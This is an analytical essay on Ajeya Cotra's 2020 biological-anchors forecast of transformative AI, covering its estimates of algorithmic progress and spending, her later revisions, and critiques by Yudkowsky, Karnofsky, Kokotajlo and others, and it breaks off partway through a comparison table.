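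Alexander's explanation is that measured progress depends heavily on how hard the task is. By 2019, matching AlexNet was easy and researchers had little reason to do it with less computation, whereas the most advanced models could still be made much more efficient. He puts the difference between easy and hard tasks at about a factor of ten. This is a fair defence of Cotra's choice of source, since she knew of only one other systematic attempt to measure the trend. It doesn't justify the adjustment, which assumed slower progress on the harder problem.

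Cotra's calculation also greatly understated her uncertainty. She used a probability distribution for R but only a single best guess per anchor for algorithmic progress. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, whom Alexander quotes, objected that fixed values for chip prices and algorithms made the model overconfident. If Cotra had treated a halving time of eight months as even a modest possibility, her calculated probability of transformative AI by 2030 would have been higher than 8%.

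### What counts as algorithmic progress

Estimates of algorithmic progress in language models now agree fairly well. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three. Epoch AI found that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months. Dario Amodei guessed in 2025 that the gain was about fourfold a year, or a halving every six months. Gundlach and colleagues inferred a gain of about threefold a year from the falling prices of openly available models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill and colleagues estimate about 3.5-fold a year using METR's time horizons.

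The agreement is less solid than it looks because Epoch AI had few data points, combined different evaluations, and could not separate better algorithms from better training data. Crox lists these weaknesses, and Epoch AI acknowledges them. Epoch AI's newsletter essay on this quantity is titled *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which is a fair description of the state of knowledge.

MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* poses the most serious challenge. Extrapolating to the largest models of 2025, it attributes 91% of the efficiency gains to innovations whose benefit depends on scale. Algorithmic progress for small models was several orders of magnitude smaller than researchers had thought.

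Suppose a new design doesn't change the computation needed to train a small model, but cuts it tenfold for a medium-sized model and a hundredfold for a very large one. A company that adopts the design and then trains larger models every year will seem to make rapid algorithmic progress compared with the old design, but none compared with the new one, because nobody has invented anything since. MIT FutureTech makes the general point that progress can look exponential against one baseline and be zero against another.

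If this is right, it helps explain why Hernandez and Brown found slow progress. They measured the computation needed to reach a low, fixed level of performance, where innovations of this kind help least. It also undermines Cotra's method of multiplying spending, chip prices and algorithms as if they were separate. A threefold gain each year may describe the largest models well while companies keep making them larger, but it would be a poor guess if budgets stopped growing.

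### Crox's check

Davidson's 2023 model of AI takeoff builds on Cotra's and adds a feedback loop in which AI contributes to AI research. Crox replaced the growth rates in Davidson's model with Epoch AI's. In the model's interactive version, effective compute grew about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's data put the rate at about 12-fold, because physical computation grew four- to fivefold each year and algorithms became three times as efficient.

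Alexander used Crox's check to explain what had gone wrong in Cotra's report. His total is 10.7-fold growth a year, made up of 3.6-fold for physical computation and 3.0-fold for algorithms. He then writes that Cotra and Davidson had expected 3.6-fold growth, but by his own account 3.6 is the measured growth of physical computation. Cotra's forecast for effective compute was lower, at least after 2025:

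| | Cotra's forecast after 2025 | Growth per year, forecast | Growth per year, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | Doubles every 2.5 years | 1.3-fold | 1.35 to 1.6-fold |
| Spending on the largest run | Doubles every 2 to 2.5 years | 1.3 to 1.4-fold | About 2.5-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Doubles every 2 to 3.5 years | 1.2 to 1.4-fold | About 3-fold |
| Effective compute | | 2.1 to 2.6-fold | 10 to 12-fold |

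Alexander's slip makes the error look smaller than it was. An increase of ten orders of magnitude takes about 18 years at 3.6-fold a year, just under 10 years at 10.7-fold a year, and 24 to 31 years at the rates Cotra used.

Alexander's report that Davidson's model gives 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers is too simple. In Crox's post, the faster growth alone moves full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the change comes from cutting the training requirement from 10^36 FLOP to 2 × 10^32, measured with 2022 algorithms.

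Crox bases the cut on what AI could do in late 2024. Models such as OpenAI's o1, trained with about 10^27 effective FLOP, could by his estimate automate about 2.5% of AI research and development tasks. Davidson had assumed that going from 1% to 100% automation takes six orders of magnitude more effective FLOP. Starting from 2.5%, a little over five remain, which puts full automation at 2 × 10^32 effective FLOP. With this change alone the model's date is 2032, and with both changes it is late 2028. Crox's "around 2030" is the average over several scenarios, in some of which growth slows.

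The 2.5% figure is the weak point. Crox says it is hard to ground in data and considers anything from 1% to 10% reasonable. His cautious scenario, which starts from 1% and assumes a longer climb from there, needs 10^35 FLOP and puts full automation in the mid-2030s. Only the change in growth rates is a clear correction of a forecasting error, because it is based on measurement, while the change in the requirement is largely a matter of judgement.

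### Which error moved the date

In the table, the estimate for spending was off by nearly as much as the one for algorithmic progress. Alexander nevertheless attributes almost all of the forecast's error to algorithmic progress, and says that correcting that estimate alone would have brought the forecast very close. A rough calculation using Cotra's own compute requirement can test this claim.

The calculation estimates when effective compute reaches 10^31 FLOP, the median of the short-horizon anchor, and 3 × 10^34 FLOP, the median of the medium-horizon anchor and roughly of the whole distribution. It starts in 2025 at 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar and assumes chips improve at Cotra's rate throughout. In her version, spending is $1 billion in 2025 and doubles every two and a half years, while algorithmic efficiency doubles every three years from 2020. In the corrected version, spending is $400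 million in 2025 and grows 2.5-fold a year until it reaches her cap, while algorithmic efficiency triples every year from 2020.

| Inputs | Reaches 10^31 FLOP | Reaches 3 × 10^34 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 2036 | 2047 |
| Corrected spending only | 2032 | 2046 |
| Hernandez and Brown's algorithm rate, unadjusted | 2032 | 2039 |
| Corrected algorithms only | 2028 | 2033 |
| Both corrected | 2027 | 2031 |

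The first row's date is about five years before the report's calculated median of 2052, so the dates are useful only for comparing rows. That comparison supports Alexander, since correcting only the assumption about algorithms makes the median requirement affordable 14 years sooner, compared with about one year for correcting only spending.

The cap on spending explains the difference. On Cotra's schedule, the largest run would cost about $400 billion by 2047, close to the cap of 1% of American output. At the faster rate, spending would reach the cap around 2032 and then grow only as fast as the economy, so faster early growth makes little difference to what a company can spend in the 2040s. It matters more if the computation required is low, because that amount would become affordable before spending reached the cap. Cotra's assumption of slow spending growth therefore lowered her probabilities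 for the 2030s.

Cotra's adjustment for the difficulty of a transformative model also delayed the forecast date considerably. If she had kept Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time, the date would have been about 2039, close to the median of 2040 that she adopted two years later for other reasons. Moving the date from 2047 to 2031 requires no change to R. Davidson's model required one because it started from a requirement at least thirty times higher.

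The forecast's errors about algorithms and spending may be linked. Whitfill and colleagues assume that algorithmic progress depends on the computation available for experiments. In their basic model, the long-run growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is a fixed multiple of the growth rate of that computation. They cite an estimate for OpenAI in which the multiple is about 0.95, with two thirds of progress attributed to researchers and one third to computation.

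With those figures, computation growing fourfold a year and staff growing 1.6-fold would make algorithms about 2.1 times as efficient each year. If computation grew only 1.7-fold, as Cotra expected after 2025, and staff did not grow at all, algorithms would become about 1.2 times as efficient each year, which is the bottom of her range. The slow algorithmic progress she forecast is therefore roughly what one should expect if spending grows slowly. On this view, part of her apparent error about algorithms came from misjudging how much money would flow into AI research.

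### AI that does AI research

Cotra's growth rates do not depend on how capable AI has become. In her calculation, a model that could do half of an AI researcher's job would have no effect on the next year's algorithms, chips or budgets. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy keeps her formula for effective compute but lets AI change all three factors.

*Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes a feedback loop in which investors see impressive demonstrations and put in more money, which pays for larger training runs. Davidson models this as a "wake-up", a date after which spending grows much faster. AI also helps researchers directly, at first with routine programming and later by designing whole systems. The 2023 model predates most of the investment boom, so the wake-up was still speculation at the time.

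The model centers on the gap between AI that could do 20% of the world's economic tasks and AI that could do all of them, with each task weighted by what people earned from it in 2020. Davidson's best guess was that crossing this gap would take four orders of magnitude more effective compute, and that getting from 1% to 20% would take two. As AI crosses the gap, it does a growing share of research. The interactive model assumes that each doubling of research effort brings 1.25 doublings of software efficiency. Once AI does the research, better software lets the same chips do more of it, so each doubling of software efficiency leads to more than one further doubling.

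According to Alexander, adding this feedback moved the median from 2053 to 2043. That is a large shift, but its size depends on how slowly everything else grows. Growing by four orders of magnitude takes ten years at 2.5-fold a year, which leaves plenty of time for AI to speed up progress, but less than four years at 12-fold. In Crox's version, AI contributes little to research until about a year before full automation, and most of the explosive growth comes afterwards. Effective compute rises by five orders of magnitude between 2022 and 2028, then by about ten more in the next two years. When growth is this fast, the feedback Cotra left out affects what happens after transformative AI much more than it affects the arrival date.

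Whether such an explosion is possible depends on what limits research. Whitfill and colleagues' basic model rules out an explosion driven by software alone, because software progress requires experiments and experiments require chips, so even a million automated researchers would be limited by the supply of chips. They chose that assumption partly because it keeps the mathematics simple, and they acknowledge that it is contestable. In Davidson's model, extra researchers help more, and the feedback loop also includes better chips.

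### Acceleration and its limits

AI progress has already sped up once since Cotra wrote. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* combines many tests into a single capability index, and finds that the best score rose almost twice as fast in the two years after the trend changed in April 2024 as in the two years before. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up by about 40% in October 2024. Automated research is an unlikely cause if Crox is right that AI could do only a few percent of research tasks at the time. Epoch AI notes that the change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and more emphasis on reinforcement learning. Some of the gain comes from computation that models use while answering, which Cotra's calculation of training costs does not include.

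Spending growth will probably be the first of the three rates to fall. Crox expects physical computation to keep growing at its current pace only until about 2030, when the next generation of data centres would cost each leading company hundreds of billions of dollars. He thinks energy might later limit a single run to about 10^29 FLOP, and the supply of chips and data might limit it to about 10^30. Whitfill and colleagues estimated how much OpenAI's projected slowdown would delay progress on METR's measure. Models would complete month-long tasks half the time by 2029 on the old trend, but not until 2033 with the slowdown. The delay is seven years for an 80% success rate.

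A slowdown would change the shape of Cotra's forecast as well as its median. With both corrections, effective compute reaches about 6 × 10^35 FLOP in 2032, when spending hits her cap. That covers well over half of her distribution for R. At the measured rates, reaching the long-horizon anchor's 10^38 FLOP would take a little over two more years. It would take more than eight if spending grew only 3% a year and algorithmic progress slowed in proportion, as Whitfill and colleagues' basic model implies.

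## How the author changed the forecast after 2020

In August 2022, two years after finishing most of the report, Cotra published new dates. She now gave TAI about a 15% chance by 2030 and a 35% chance by 2036, with a median of about 2040. The early part of the forecast had moved by about six years and the later part by ten or more:

| Probability of TAI | Year in the 2020 forecast | Year in the 2022 forecast |
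|---|---|---|
| 10% | About 2032 | About 2026 |
| 15% | 2036 | 2030 |
| 50% | About 2050 | About 2040 |
| 60% | About 2064 | 2050 |

Raising the probability of TAI by 2036 from 15% to 35% triples the odds. Cotra took this to imply that what she had seen and worked out since 2020 was three times as likely in a world where TAI arrives by 2036 as in one where it doesn't. That follows only if "TAI by 2036" meant the same thing in 2020 and 2022, but she had also changed her picture of TAI by then.

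Cotra's new probabilities were spread unevenly over time. Commenters noticed that she gave TAI a 10% chance of arriving by 2026, added only 5 percentage points over the next four years, and then added 20 over the six after that. The chance per year also fell from almost 4% in the late 2030s to 1% in the 2040s. Cotra defended the drop by arguing that the spending boom could not last for decades, and that progress would slow if it ended without TAI. One commenter agreed that progress would slow at some point, but replied that she would have to be very sure this would happen right around 2040.

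### A lower bar for TAI

The most important reason Cotra listed for changing her forecast was that she now thought a narrower set of abilities would be enough for transformative AI. In 2020 she had imagined a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. In 2022 she thought it would be enough for a model to automate most of the work of AI researchers and engineers, because it could then speed up the remaining progress. For example, if AI developers made the field ten times as fast, work toward an AI scientist that would take people ten years would take about one.

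If the speed-up is real, Cotra has changed her forecast, because the old milestone follows the new one within a year or so and both dates move earlier. Otherwise, she has mostly redefined the milestone so that it is easier to reach. One commenter thought she was assuming that a shortage of human labour holds AI research back, when computation limits even many small experiments. The benchmark results that had impressed her came from fairly simple, mostly familiar techniques and a lot of computation, and replacing the researchers would not have supplied more computation. Whitfill and colleagues' basic model, which rules out an explosion driven by software alone, rests on the same objection.

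Cotra's second reason, that training with quick feedback might be enough, depends heavily on the first. She had expected long horizons because she thought a transformative model would need to pick up new skills efficiently, and by 2022 she had seen little evidence that training this ability required less computation than before. But she no longer thought the first transformative models would need it. Programming offers an enormous supply of examples, including public code, companies' private code and recordings of engineers' keystrokes. A program also contains much of the reasoning that went into it, unlike a biology paper, which leaves out a lot of the thinking and experimenting. A model could therefore learn AI research from masses of data, even if it learned inefficiently, and its successors could learn efficiently.

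She also gave explicit weight to what is essentially a language model scaled up to about the size of a brain. Her short-horizon anchor had assumed an average of about 32 seconds of experience per training example. Using the language model's figure of about one second instead cuts the computation in her formula by a factor of about 30. This reduction came from thinking more about which model would count as transformative, not from measuring how much training such a model needs.

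### The evidence from 2020 to 2022

Some of her other reasons did come from events. Deep learning had kept improving as companies scaled it up. She had given this an 80% chance of eventually producing TAI with a large but not astronomical amount of computation, so two more years without a wall raised her confidence only modestly. AI had also beaten forecasters' expectations on several benchmarks, including tests of mathematics and general knowledge. She was unsure how much to make of that, because her method said little about what models should be able to do in the near term. (She asked how good a mouse would be at coding if breeders had selected mice for it over millennia.)

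She also corrected her estimate of how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. It was nearly ten times as much as she had assumed, the product of three corrections by factors of 2.5, 2.5 and 1.5. At the growth rates in her model, a tenfold increase takes two to three years. She changed the starting point but kept the same rate of improvement.

Her remaining reason was a feedback loop that Davidson was then modeling, in which profitable AI attracts more research spending and does some of the research itself.

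She had three reasons for later dates, which she considered much weaker:

- Hoffmann and colleagues had found in 2022, in a result known as Chinchilla, that training data should grow in proportion to a model's size. The report had assumed slower growth, with an exponent of 0.8.
- Companies had not turned language models into many useful products. She had expected assistants that could write emails and do simple shopping, and coding tools that excited people more than OpenAI's Codex did.
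- After a downturn that hit technology companies hard, a $1 billion training run by 2025 seemed a little less likely. (The eventual shortfall was small.)

Some readers were puzzled that the Chinchilla result, a better way to train models, could make the predicted arrival of TAI later. This happened because Cotra fixed the size of the model by comparison with the brain, and the result implied that a model of that size needs more data. If she had started from a level of performance instead, the same result would have implied that TAI needs less compute. One reader thought it very wrong to rely so much on the brain comparison that good news for AI developers pushed the predicted date back, which is a fair complaint about the method.

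None of these reasons was a direct correction to the rate of algorithmic progress Cotra had assumed, which turned out to be the most important error. In 2022 a reader asked whether she still assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubled every two and a half years, when newer data suggested one year. She moved her forecast in the right direction largely for other reasons. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten raised this in an argument over whether she was responding to evidence or social pressure, but conceded that nobody could show it was social pressure.

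The mood among Cotra's friends and colleagues might explain the revision. She wrote that most of her social group already felt that TAI was near, that she constantly heard her dates were too late and hardly ever that they were too early, and that she spent most of her time picturing worlds where things move fast. She also saw a reason she might revise too little, since a large revision would make her earlier views look less reasonable. Public excitement about chatbots cannot explain the revision, which came about four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

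### Forecasts from 2023 to 2026

Cotra kept publishing forecasts, but for different milestones:

| When | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | AI could replace 99% of the fully remote jobs of the time | Median of 13 years, or about 2036 |
| Around the end of 2024 | AI has the effect of ten times as much labour in AI research | 25% by 2028, median 2031–32 |
| 2025 | AI beats the best human experts at tasks done remotely from a computer | Probably in the early 2030s |
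| January 2026 | AI could take over nearly all AI research at the leading company | 10% by the end of 2026 |
| January 2026 | AI beats the world's leading expert in any domain, at similar speed and cost | 5% by the end of 2026 |

Most of these dates are not comparable, but two comparisons are reasonably safe. The milestone Cotra used in 2023 is close to the virtual worker she had in mind in 2020, so her median for roughly the same milestone moved from about 2050 to about 2036. The milestone she used in 2025 is harder than the 2023 one, since an AI that beats the best experts at remote work could presumably do almost any remote job. She still expected it sooner, so her forecast must have moved earlier by at least a few more years.

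The 2023 forecast comes from a written debate with Kokotajlo, whose median was 4 years, and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI, whose median was 40. *AI Timelines*, by Habryka, Cotra and colleagues, explains that Cotra and Kokotajlo differed partly over how long companies could easily keep training bigger models. For a few years, companies could do this just by buying more of the available chips, but after that the chip industry itself would have to expand faster. Kokotajlo thought TAI would probably arrive before that point, while Cotra thought it would probably arrive later.

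Cotra said in the debate that Kokotajlo had been more right than she was in 2020, both about how fast things would move and about how developers would build TAI, which was from language models and a lot of tinkering. She named six others who had been more right, including Karnofsky and Christiano. She can't have meant only their forecast dates for TAI, because Christiano's had been similar to hers in 2020. But she had also expected products to arrive sooner than they did, as those of 2023 were about what she had naively pictured for 2021.

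About a year later, in a comment under *AI Timelines*, she wrote that her forecast had moved substantially earlier. AI had improved almost twice as fast as she expected at tasks that take people a few hours, and the gains seemed to carry over to real use. But she still had no assistant that could book her flights, which she had expected to see before AI could do hour-long coding tasks. If she had also had such an assistant, she wrote, her forecast would have matched that of Kokotajlo, whose median for AGI was 2027.

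She remained more cautious than many people in the industry. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, she described a panel at DealBook in New York where the moderator asked whether AI would more likely than not be able to do everything humans can do by 2030. Seven or eight of the roughly ten panellists raised their hands, but she did not. Most of the panel then said AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the following ten years, which made her doubt that they had taken the definition seriously.

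### The 24-hour forecast

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest time horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours. Claude Opus 4.5 then held the record, at just under five hours. Time horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, and at that rate the record would be somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. She added a few hours in case the recent trend was faster, and gave an 80% chance that the record would be below about 40 hours.

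She withdrew the forecast seven weeks later. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR had measured Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. At the old rate of doubling, the time horizon would reach about 36 hours in another ten months, so her forecast was probably too low even if progress had not sped up. She now guessed over 100 hours, which would require three doublings in those ten months.

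The measurement alone was weak evidence. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and 12 hours was also within the interval for Opus 4.5. Cotra, who by then worked at METR, did not take the exact figure literally and put more weight on the hardest problems. METR estimated that 19 tasks in its suite would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. Outside the suite, AI agents had written a web browser and a compiler, which would take a person weeks or months, though such jobs have unusually precise specifications.

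Cotra doubted that METR could write enough long tasks to measure time horizons through the end of the year, or that time horizons would still mean much by then. A month of programming can usually be split into smaller jobs, so an AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to keep making progress on a project of any size. She thought this probably wouldn't fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

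Her January forecast for Epoch AI's capability index also stayed close to the trend. She expected the best score to rise from 154 to 169 by the end of 2026, and it had recently been rising by 15.5 points a year.

### Revisions in one direction

Cotra's main forecasts moved earlier in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. This counts against her because good forecasters should not be able to predict which way they will revise next, as FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) puts it. If a forecaster gives an event 15% today and is sure to give it 35% next year, the forecaster already has reason to say 35%. If next year's figure is equally likely to be 15% or 35%, today's should be 25%. In general, today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster might hold later:

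P(today) = E[P(later)]

The rule applies to the probability of a fixed event and doesn't hold exactly for median dates. If an event has a 5% chance of happening each year, the median date is always between 13 and 14 years away, so it moves a year later for each year that passes without the event. Cotra's median dates moved earlier despite this effect.

The same rule limits how often a well-calibrated probability should rise a long way. Suppose 15% was the right probability in 2020 for TAI by 2036. In some possible futures, Cotra would later raise it to 50% or more, and TAI would have to arrive by 2036 in at least half of those. Since TAI arrives by then in only 15% of all futures, she could make such a large revision in at most 30% of them. For a rise to 35%, the limit is about 43%, so her 2022 revision was unremarkable on its own. If by 2025 she thought TAI by 2036 more likely than not,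 as her comments about the early 2030s suggest, she had made a revision that a calibrated forecaster starting at 15% would make less than a third of the time. This is a reason to suspect that the 2020 probability was poorly calibrated, but it is far from proof.

Cotra's defenders can reply that her revisions share one cause. If algorithms improve threefold a year and a forecaster has assumed much less, evidence of the faster progress appears gradually in benchmarks, products and budgets, and each piece is a reason to move the forecast earlier. This explains the early revisions better than the later ones. A forecaster who has found that a trend is faster than expected should allow for that in the next forecast, but in January 2026 Cotra allowed only a few extra hours.

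Her errors went in both directions, though. In her December 2024 forecasts for AI in 2025, she was too optimistic about nearly every benchmark but too pessimistic about AI companies' revenue, which reached about $30 billion a year rather than the $17 billion she expected. Moving every forecast earlier would have made her benchmark forecasts for 2025 worse.

Other forecasters changed direction more than once. According to FutureSearch, most of those it tracked moved their forecasts earlier between 2023 and 2025, several moved them later during 2025, and everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research became more sceptical of very early dates, but in a 2026 post for the organisation he expected faster progress that year than in 2025. Under the rule, one would expect such reversals from people following noisy evidence, although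 forecasters who all turn at the same time are probably reacting to the same few models.

FutureSearch also notes that most famous people in AI make no precise forecasts, and those who do seldom revise them. Cotra's revisions are easy to see because she published dates and probabilities each time, usually with her reasons. Someone who names a year once and never updates it leaves no revisions to examine, even if the year turns out to be wrong.

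## What critics said at the time and whether they were right

Cotra came to think that her 2020 date was too late, but that doesn't show she could have known better in 2020. One way to check is to look at what her critics said at the time. The fairest objections to judge are those made before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, because many people changed their forecasts soon afterwards.

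The most sweeping criticism came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who has written about advanced AI since the 1990s. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, published in December 2021, is a long imaginary conversation in which he argues with the roboticist Hans Moravec in 1988, with someone in 2006 who has added up the computation of evolution, and with Open Philanthropy in 2020. He thought they were all making the same mistake.

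### Brains, watts and thirty years

Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10^13 operations per second and predicted that supercomputers would match it by about 2010. He was nearly right about the hardware, which arrived in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow. Yudkowsky argued that the arrival date of such AI depends on how much computation people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computation a mind takes at each level of knowledge. Moravec could graph the available computation but knew almost nothing about the other two factors. Yudkowsky thought Cotra was in the same position, because an engineered system would use computation so differently from a brain that the brain's figure could not show how much the system would need.

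He compared this with a forecast based on energy use. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AGI for the year engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. People see that this is absurd because they know roughly how brains and chips use power. He argued that if they knew as much about how brains and future AIs compute, they would find Cotra's comparison just as absurd.

The analogy is weaker than it looks because early computers already drew far more power than the brain's 20 watts, so power consumption would have failed as a predictor, whereas AI has become more able as developers have used more computation. Carl Shulman, a researcher who commented under the essay, pointed out that the computation available for AI had grown by many orders of magnitude and the human labour by only a few, so forecasters should give computation the most attention. Alexander concluded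 in Astral Codex Ten that improvement since 2020 had come from computation. This supports Cotra's decision to measure progress in effective compute, but her use of the brain to estimate how much is enough for transformative AI remains mostly untested.

Yudkowsky also distrusted the date itself, because 2050 was thirty years after the 2020 forecast. The writer Charles Platt had observed that forecasters always put human-level AI thirty years away, and Yudkowsky suspected that Cotra's model had enough adjustable inputs to produce whatever date sounded reasonable. Commenters checked Platt's law against a collection of past forecasts, and one commenter put the median gap since 1994 at about 35 years. The forecasting researcher Matthew Barnett thought that was close enough for a half-joking law.

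Karnofsky disagreed in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. He thought a trend line through the data would have given a date later than 2050. He also knew several people who had read the report and arrived at medians of 15 years or less, while his own was 40 years, so the report did not lead all its readers to the same estimate.

The report's resemblance to older biological forecasts is a weakness only if those forecasts were bad. Karnofsky expected TAI around 2060, and judged against that date, he found Moravec's forecast of 2010 to 2020 impressive for 1988, when most people would have said that nothing of the kind was close. Other commenters doubted that Moravec had meant 2010. In his book *Mind Children*, he expected a $10 million supercomputer to match the brain before 2010 but a $1,000 personal computer to do so only by 2030, and one passage puts human equivalence 40 years away,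 in 2028. If AGI arrives in the late 2020s, as some people now expect, a biological forecast will have worked very well forty years ahead. It is therefore too early to know whether Yudkowsky was right to call this kind of forecasting "The Trick That Never Works" in his subtitle.

### New methods

Yudkowsky's best argument was that researchers keep finding ways to build AI with less computation. In 1988 a chess program searched through possible moves and needed hardly any training. In 2007 the leading entry in Netflix's million-dollar contest to predict film ratings combined 107 models, because nobody knew how to get much better predictions from a single large one. By 2020 developers were using enormous amounts of computation to train single networks. Nobody in 1988 could have predicted when these changes would happen, and more could happen in the thirty years to 2050.

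Cotra's model did include a rate of improvement in algorithms, so Yudkowsky tested it by applying that rate to the past. He calculated that it implied AI had become about 50 times as efficient between 2006 and 2021. A team using 2006 methods and 50 times as much computation should then have been able to match anything built by 2021. Similarly, AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016, should have needed only 8 to 16 times as much computation with 2006 methods, which Yudkowsky didn't believe.

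Cotra replied in the comments that the answer depends on what the team is allowed to do. Her requirement for a given year is the computation a strong team would need to solve the task within a few years, starting from that year's knowledge and with practically unlimited money. The team could invent missing ideas along the way. On that definition, she thought researchers could have matched GPT's performance a couple of years earlier with somewhat more computation, and AlphaGo's several years earlier with significantly more. Her definition is coherent, but it makes the rate of algorithmic progress almost impossible to measure, because nobody runs such projects.

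Christiano had commissioned experiments that provided data from chess, using Fritz, the program that won the world computer championship in 1995. With modern software, a team could have won that championship using about a fiftieth of the computation. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by a factor of well over a thousand, so hardware looks more important than software. But software looks more important for reaching the standard of 2015, because the old software hardly improves beyond a certain point however much computation it gets. This is what one would expect from Yudkowsky's argument, and MIT FutureTech later found a similar dependence on scale in language models.

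His objection also applies to Cotra's limits on algorithmic progress, which got little attention. Cotra assumed that by 2100 better algorithms could reduce the computation required by at most a hundredfold for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors and a thousandfold for the medium-horizon anchor. At the threefold yearly gain since measured in language models, a hundredfold improvement takes a little over four years and a thousandfold improvement a little over six. The gains may not carry over fully to a transformative model, but a forecaster who took the history of AI methods seriously would have set much higher limits.

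The claim that new methods made 2050 too late is harder to defend. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, the character who speaks for Open Philanthropy points out that Moravec, using the same reasoning in 1988, would have expected AI before 2010. Yudkowsky admits that this objection has some merit. The character then presses him on a contradiction. If Cotra's brute-force route would work, her date is a kind of upper limit, and new methods can only bring it forward. But Yudkowsky thought the route probably wouldn't work, in which case TAI requires a new method, which could arrive after 2050. One reader who accepted his argument about new methods concluded that the date should be later.

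Yudkowsky concedes the point and makes two separate claims. He argues that the biological estimate provides very little information about the date, and that 2050 is too late on his own view of AI. The second claim has held up well so far, but it does not follow from his criticism of the method. He gives no year of his own in the essay, but admits that he seems to act as if his median were well before 2050.

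In his one prediction about the method, he mostly suspected that the GPT design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he imagined for GPT-4. Nobody has trained a model of quite that kind and size, but training runs much bigger than GPT-4's have brought steady gains, so the guess looks wrong.

### Bound or forecast

Karnofsky's main reply was that Yudkowsky had attacked an assumption the report did not make. Cotra had estimated when one expensive route to transformative AI would become affordable, and had said that somebody might well take a cheaper one. Karnofsky thought that something not too far from GPT, after decades of further work, was a strong contender. Deep learning had produced most of the previous decade's breakthroughs, and he saw no reason to be confident that something else would replace it by 2040. Nothing has replaced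 it so far, which supports his view.

He had already set out what the report did justify in his November 2021 post on bounding AI timelines. For each of three years, Karnofsky gave his own probability and the range outside which he would struggle to see where somebody was coming from:

| TAI by | His probability | Range he found defensible |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
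| 2100 | About two thirds | One third to 90% |

An upper limit on the date of TAI supports only the lower ends of these probability ranges. If brute force will probably be affordable by 2060, a 5% chance of TAI by then is hard to defend, but this puts no cap on the chance by 2036. Karnofsky's cap of 50% for 2036 rested on his own judgement that every case he had heard for such an early date needed several uncertain things to go right. In his reply to Yudkowsky, he accepted that the report gave people with other reasons for early dates no reason to change their minds. Of all his numbers, the cap has held up worst, since many forecasters now put their median before 2036.

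Readers mostly took the report as a forecast rather than an upper limit on when transformative AI would arrive. Cotra had invited this by calling the output a rough central estimate, neither conservative nor aggressive. In his 2022 summary in Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gave the report's probabilities for three dates without presenting them as limits. One participant in the debate wrote that the report had lengthened their timelines by exposing weak arguments for early dates. Yudkowsky had met someone who was puzzled and even offended that he did not move his estimate towards Open Philanthropy's. That would be a strange reaction to an upper limit, which is consistent with expecting an earlier date.

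Karnofsky's reading defends the report's logic well. But he published it fourteen months after the report, and it doesn't describe how people were using the number.

### Kokotajlo's rerun

Kokotajlo, who had compared the report to a proper climate model, kept Cotra's structure but replaced her numbers. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, published in March 2021, he imagined what people could build with the ideas of 2020 and a trillion times more computation than GPT-3 used, or 10^35 FLOP. (OOM stands for order of magnitude.) He thought this would probably be enough for TAI and invited sceptics to say what would stop it. Cotra gave it about a 50% chance. Kokotajlo chose his own probability for each order of magnitude, drawing on the six anchors and everything else he knew.

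Daniel Kokotajlo later recalled that he went through Ajeya Cotra's spreadsheet, changed each input to what he believed, and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that people start from an intuition and look for inputs that fit it, since the same method could produce 2030 or 2050. Kokotajlo replied that he didn't think his intuition had come first, because working with the model had changed his mind about the date. He agreed that people in general fit models to their intuitions. He saw a model as a tool for stating and refining intuitions, and sometimes for changing them.

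Yudkowsky is right that no one could use the model to decide whether to believe 2030 or 2050, but it did help people find out where they disagreed. Kokotajlo and Cotra could name the main number they differed on, the chance that 10^35 FLOP would be enough. They also shared a list of growth rates that anyone could check within a few years, whereas if they had only traded intuitions about 2030 and 2050, they would have had nothing to check until 2030.

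Kokotajlo's date now looks far better than Cotra's, but possibly for the wrong reason. By the rough calculation used earlier, a developer in 2030 could afford about 6 × 10^28 effective FLOP at Cotra's growth rates. To get a median of 2030 by changing only the compute requirement, Kokotajlo would have had to lower hers to that amount, by a factor of about 500,000. At the growth rates measured since, developers passed that amount around 2025 without producing TAI. At the same measured rates, Cotra's requirement becomes affordable in about 2031.

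This is somewhat unfair to him, because he also adjusted the other inputs and had worried that the requirement would fall faster than Cotra projected. But his published argument was mainly about how much computation would be enough, and the forecast could have reached a date near 2030 without changing that estimate.

### Single values and a few guesses

Barnett found a different fault in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, which he published in February 2022. Cotra's final curve left out any doubt about chip prices, algorithms and spending, because she had entered them as single numbers. Marius Hobbhahn made the same objection in November 2022, shortly before ChatGPT, and also rebuilt the model with his own best guesses:

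| | Cotra (2020) | Hobbhahn (2022) |
|---|---|---|
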